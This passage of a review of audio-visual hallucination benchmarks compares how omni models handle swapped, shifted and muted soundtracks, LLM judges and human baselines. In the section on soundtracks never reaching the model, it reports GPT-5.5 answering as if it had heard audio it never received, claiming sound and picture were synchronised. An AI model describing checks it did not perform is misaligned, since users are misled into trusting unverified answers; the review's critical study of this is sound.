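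The prompt probably explains much of the remaining gap to zero on muted clips, because it presupposes a sound, whereas AVHBench's questions can be answered "no". But a prompt that encourages more suspicion doesn't necessarily improve judgement, as Qwen2.5-Omni's results in *Senses Wide Shut* showed.

"Gemini" also refers to different models in different tests. It is 1.5 Pro or Flash in CMM, 2.0 or 2.5 in most of the swap tests, and 3.1 Pro in THUD, although THUD's main results table labels it only "Gemini". Gemini's contrasting results on SVHalluc's swapped narrations and THUD's swapped soundtracks therefore come from two different models as well as two different prompts.

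### Swaps that are too strange or too obvious

A clip of a church bell that barks is unlike nearly anything in a model's training data, so a failure on it might be due to its strangeness and be a poor guide to everyday use. CMM's unedited clips are evidence that strangeness isn't the full explanation, because models also reported hearing objects that were visible but silent in ordinary footage.

But the effect does seem larger in swapped clips. Selvakumar and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Omni described the sound far less well in swapped clips than in matched ones, whereas on AVHBench's sound questions the picture didn't make the model's answers worse overall. A failure rate from swapped clips therefore shows what a model does when the picture is no guide to the sound, not how often it invents sounds in ordinary videos.

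An obvious swap has the opposite weakness in tests of whether sound and picture match, because a model can pass by noticing that a kitchen doesn't sound like a motorway. *MOZAIC* (Raza, Hafez and colleagues, November 2026) uses a much subtler edit to test whether models can detect faked faces and voices in clips of people talking. To fake a voice, a converter makes the speaker sound like another person of the same gender while keeping the words and their timing. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 43.6% of the clips in which only the picture was fake, but 7.5% of those in which only the voice was. The picture need not contradict the new voice, so the voice-only fakes test whether a model can detect fakes more than whether it can compare sound with picture.

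Editing can leave traces in any clip, and the same benchmark controls for this carefully. Voice conversion ends with a program called a vocoder, which rebuilds the sound wave and slightly alters it. Raza and colleagues therefore passed the genuine voices through a vocoder as well, so that its traces wouldn't distinguish the fakes. They also gave all clips the same final encoding and confirmed that simple classifiers working from file, frame and audio statistics did little better than chance.

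Detectors trained to identify which streams in a clip are fake seem to have learned to recognize the output of particular tools. The best one was right on 98.4% of clips, but on only 78.3% when its training had not included the program that swapped the faces. Models trained on THUD's shifted clips or AVID's altered soundtracks have not been tested this way, and their gains could also shrink.

### Language models as judges

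When models answer in their own words, another language model usually scores the answers. Researchers have checked some of these judges more thoroughly than others. Selvakumar and colleagues found that their judge agreed well with two human raters. Raza and colleagues reviewed 400 of their judge's scores by hand and kept models from the judge's family out of the evaluation. The judge in *C³PO*, Qwen3-Omni, is also one of the models being tested, although Mukherjee and colleagues did additional checks on its decisions.

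Wen and colleagues do not report comparing GPT-5.4's labels with people's. Such a comparison seems necessary because Ming-Omni's results on muted clips are contradictory, with 54.9% reports of silence but more than 63% descriptions of sound.

The two figures may differ because GPT-5.4 sorted the answers into different categories for each. For the main table, it chose between "muted" and three labels for answers that accepted the sound. For the error analysis, it chose between silence, a description of sound and a description of the picture alone. An answer such as "there is no speech, only faint background noise" could count as silence under one set of labels and as an invented sound under the other. If this explains the difference, the judge's instructions changed Ming-Omni's result by at least 18 points.

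Even with simple formats, researchers still have to decide how to handle answers that a program can't read. Kim and colleagues let models try up to five times. Raza and colleagues count unreadable answers as wrong, and force four of the open models to choose a valid option. Al Nazi and colleagues leave unreadable answers out of the calculation. A model that formats its answers poorly would get a different score under each rule, regardless of what it heard.

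### When the soundtrack never reaches the model

A model that doesn't receive the soundtrack can give the same answers as one that ignores it. Wen and colleagues left GPT-5.5 out of THUD's main table because the interface they used gave it video frames but no sound. When they asked it about the sound anyway, it answered as if it had received the audio.

In one clip, a man falls and the soundtrack is 2.39 seconds late. GPT-5.5 answered that sound and picture appeared to be synchronised, that the impact lined up with the fall, and that any offset was probably below 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. It also said yes when asked whether the sound of a swapped clip matched the picture.

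These are bad answers, because a user would reasonably conclude that the model had checked the sound. But they are not evidence that the picture overrode the sound, since there was no sound to override. The paper's abstract still names OpenAI and Google as providers whose models infer sounds from the picture without verifying the soundtrack. The paper tested only one OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, so its main results support that claim only for Google.

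If Wen and colleagues had not known about the interface, GPT-5.5 might have seemed to behave like Qwen3-Omni, which called almost every clip synchronised. Qwen3-Omni also takes in a video's sound only when the right setting is on. Wen and colleagues turned that setting on, and their retrained version of the model did well on timing. This is good evidence that the setting worked, because the model could hardly have judged timing from the frames alone.

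Other studies have less extreme versions of the problem. In Al Nazi and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini received written descriptions of the recordings, produced by GPT-4o-mini Audio, instead of the recordings themselves. The researchers warn that its results aren't directly comparable with those of other models. In one of their tests, Ma and Lin used an interface that accepts only one image, so the model received the full soundtrack but only the middle frame of the video. If an object appears a second after that frame, the model's input includes its sound but not its image, even if the benchmark's answer key counts it as visible.

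An easy safeguard is to ask each model to transcribe a spoken sentence that nobody could guess from the picture. A correct transcript proves that the sound reached the model. Zhang and colleagues did something similar for SVHalluc when they measured how accurately Qwen3-Omni transcribed the speech.

### How well people do

A low score means less if people would also do badly. Five of the studies provide some kind of human comparison:

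| Test | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AVI-Bench | Six people answered questions about sounds and visible things | 99.5% and 97.0%, against 80.8% and 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| C³PO | People answered a sample of 250 items | 88.6%, against 73.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on all items |
| OMD-Bench | Annotators identified an object or event from one input at a time | 94.5% from real video, 94.4% from text, 93.1% from real sound |
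| AVHBench | Three annotators checked the yes-or-no questions | All three agreed on 94.4% |
| AVID | Three annotators judged whether 300 videos contained a mismatch | Close agreement (a kappa of 0.85) |

Only AVI-Bench and C³PO compare people with models on the same kind of conflict. In both, the people had help, either replays or a warning about conflicts. The OMD-Bench figures show that people can recognise the material, but not what they would answer when the inputs clash. The annotators decided the right answers for those cases, so they can't serve as an independent comparison. Agreement between annotators shows that a question has a clear answer for people who are looking for one.

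*Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* assumes that most people could, with some effort, describe what they see or hear and ignore the distraction. That is very plausible for a dog barking over a picture of a church bell, but less obvious for the other tests. Neither THUD nor SVHalluc has a human score. People would probably score close to 100% on THUD's muted clips, since they notice silence, but they could score well below that on its swapped clips, since many would describe both the sound and the picture without mentioning the mismatch. Until someone measures this, we can't tell how much of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 82% failure rate on the swapped clips is a failure by human standards.

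### Do the results apply to the newest models?

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published swap or mute test of Gemini 3.8, Gemini 4 or Qwen3.8-Omni. The most recent models with detailed results from such tests are Gemini 3.1 Pro and open models from the first half of the year.

Developers' reports don't necessarily fill the gap. Qwen Team compares Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash and other models on 18 audio-visual benchmarks, covering long videos, captions, conversation and spatial hearing. It presents none of them as a test with mismatched clips, and the list does not include AVHBench, CMM or MMA-Bench. The WeMM-Video developers did publish an AVHBench score in November.

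The new models are clearly better at ordinary audio-visual tasks. On OmniVideoBench, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash scored 63.4%, up from 53.8% for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 65.2%. But this benchmark mostly tests how well models combine sound and picture that complement each other. *PACD* (2026), which proposes another method of reducing hallucination, uses OmniVideoBench to check general reasoning and AVHBench, CMM and SVHalluc to measure hallucination.

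A model may be able to score high on a general benchmark without using the sound much. Tao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,014 multiple-choice questions for *LVOmniBench* about videos of 10 to 90 minutes, and revised or removed those that Gemini could answer from the picture or the sound alone. Gemini 3 Flash still got 46.2% right from the picture alone, compared with 59.0% with the sound added and 25% for guessing. Qwen3-Omni scored 35.8% with both, slightly below the 36.3% of Qwen3-VL, a model of similar size that can't process sound.

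In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training raised Qwen3-Omni's accuracy on THUD's timing test by nearly 49 points but changed its scores on Daily-Omni and WorldSense, both of which appear in Qwen Team's list, by 0.3 points or less. A model's scores on those two benchmarks can therefore be nearly the same whether it does well or badly on the timing test.

Nor has a newer model always been more resistant than its predecessor. Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni have both taken most of the tests, with these results in percent:

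| Test | What the score counts | Qwen2.5-Omni | Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| LVOmniBench | Right answers about long videos | 32.0 | 35.8 |
| AVHBench | Right answers on whether a visible object makes a sound | 73.0 | 77.0 |
| CMM | Right answers about sounds in the visual-dominance subset | 64.5 | 81.3 |
| SyncRA | Phrases matched to the right scene in all four versions | 2.25 | 13.25 |
| Senses Wide Shut | False details about the sound rejected | 0.6 | 23.6 |
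| MMA-Bench | Sounds named correctly in swapped clips | 25.2 | 14.6 |
| SVHalluc | Swapped narrations rejected | 69 | 10 |

Qwen3-Omni is better in the first five rows and worse in the last two. It gains on *Senses Wide Shut* partly because it objects more readily. The general scores alone would not have predicted its collapse on swapped narrations.

Three recent benchmarks come closer to testing newer models on mismatched clips, though none does exactly that. *MuLA-Bench* (2026) tests how well models understand long recordings without any picture. On questions that depend on acoustic evidence, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 55.3%, compared with 26.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 11.6% for Qwen3-Omni. This improvement probably matters for clips with swapped soundtracks, because most of the gain from training on MMA-Bench came from naming sounds better. The older failure rates on such clips may therefore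 overstate how often Gemini 3.8 Flash would fail, although recognizing sounds better wouldn't by itself make a model mention that a sound doesn't belong.

*Omni2Web* (2026) has models build websites from recordings in which the timing of a speaker's words and a cursor's movements matters. Shifting the sound by five seconds in either direction lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's score by 11.7 points and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus's by 13.7, roughly a quarter of their usual scores on that part of the benchmark. Both models must have used the timing, which many older models failed to do in tests with shifted sound. But a model that noticed the constant shift could have corrected for it, so the drop suggests that these two mostly treated the false timing as correct.

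MOZAIC is the only one of the three that includes both a Gemini 3.8 model and altered soundtracks with pictures. The task was to identify whether the picture, the voice, both or neither was fake. Gemini 3.8 Flash was right 31.6% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 35.6%. Ola, an open model that answered "only the picture" for 96% of the clips, scored 32.5%. Gemini 3.8 Flash varied its answers more sensibly than Ola but was no more accurate. Flash models are smaller and faster than Pro models, so its lower score than Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't show that the newer generation is worse.

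Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash can also work as an agent, which the older tests don't cover. It fetches parts of a long video as it needs them and can hand the sound and the picture to separate subagents. Working this way raised its OmniVideoBench score from 63.4% to 67.8%. A subagent that receives only the soundtrack can't be misled by the picture, so this arrangement might prevent many video-driven errors, provided the main model relies on the subagent's report when it conflicts with the picture. THUD's muted clips would be a simple way to test this.
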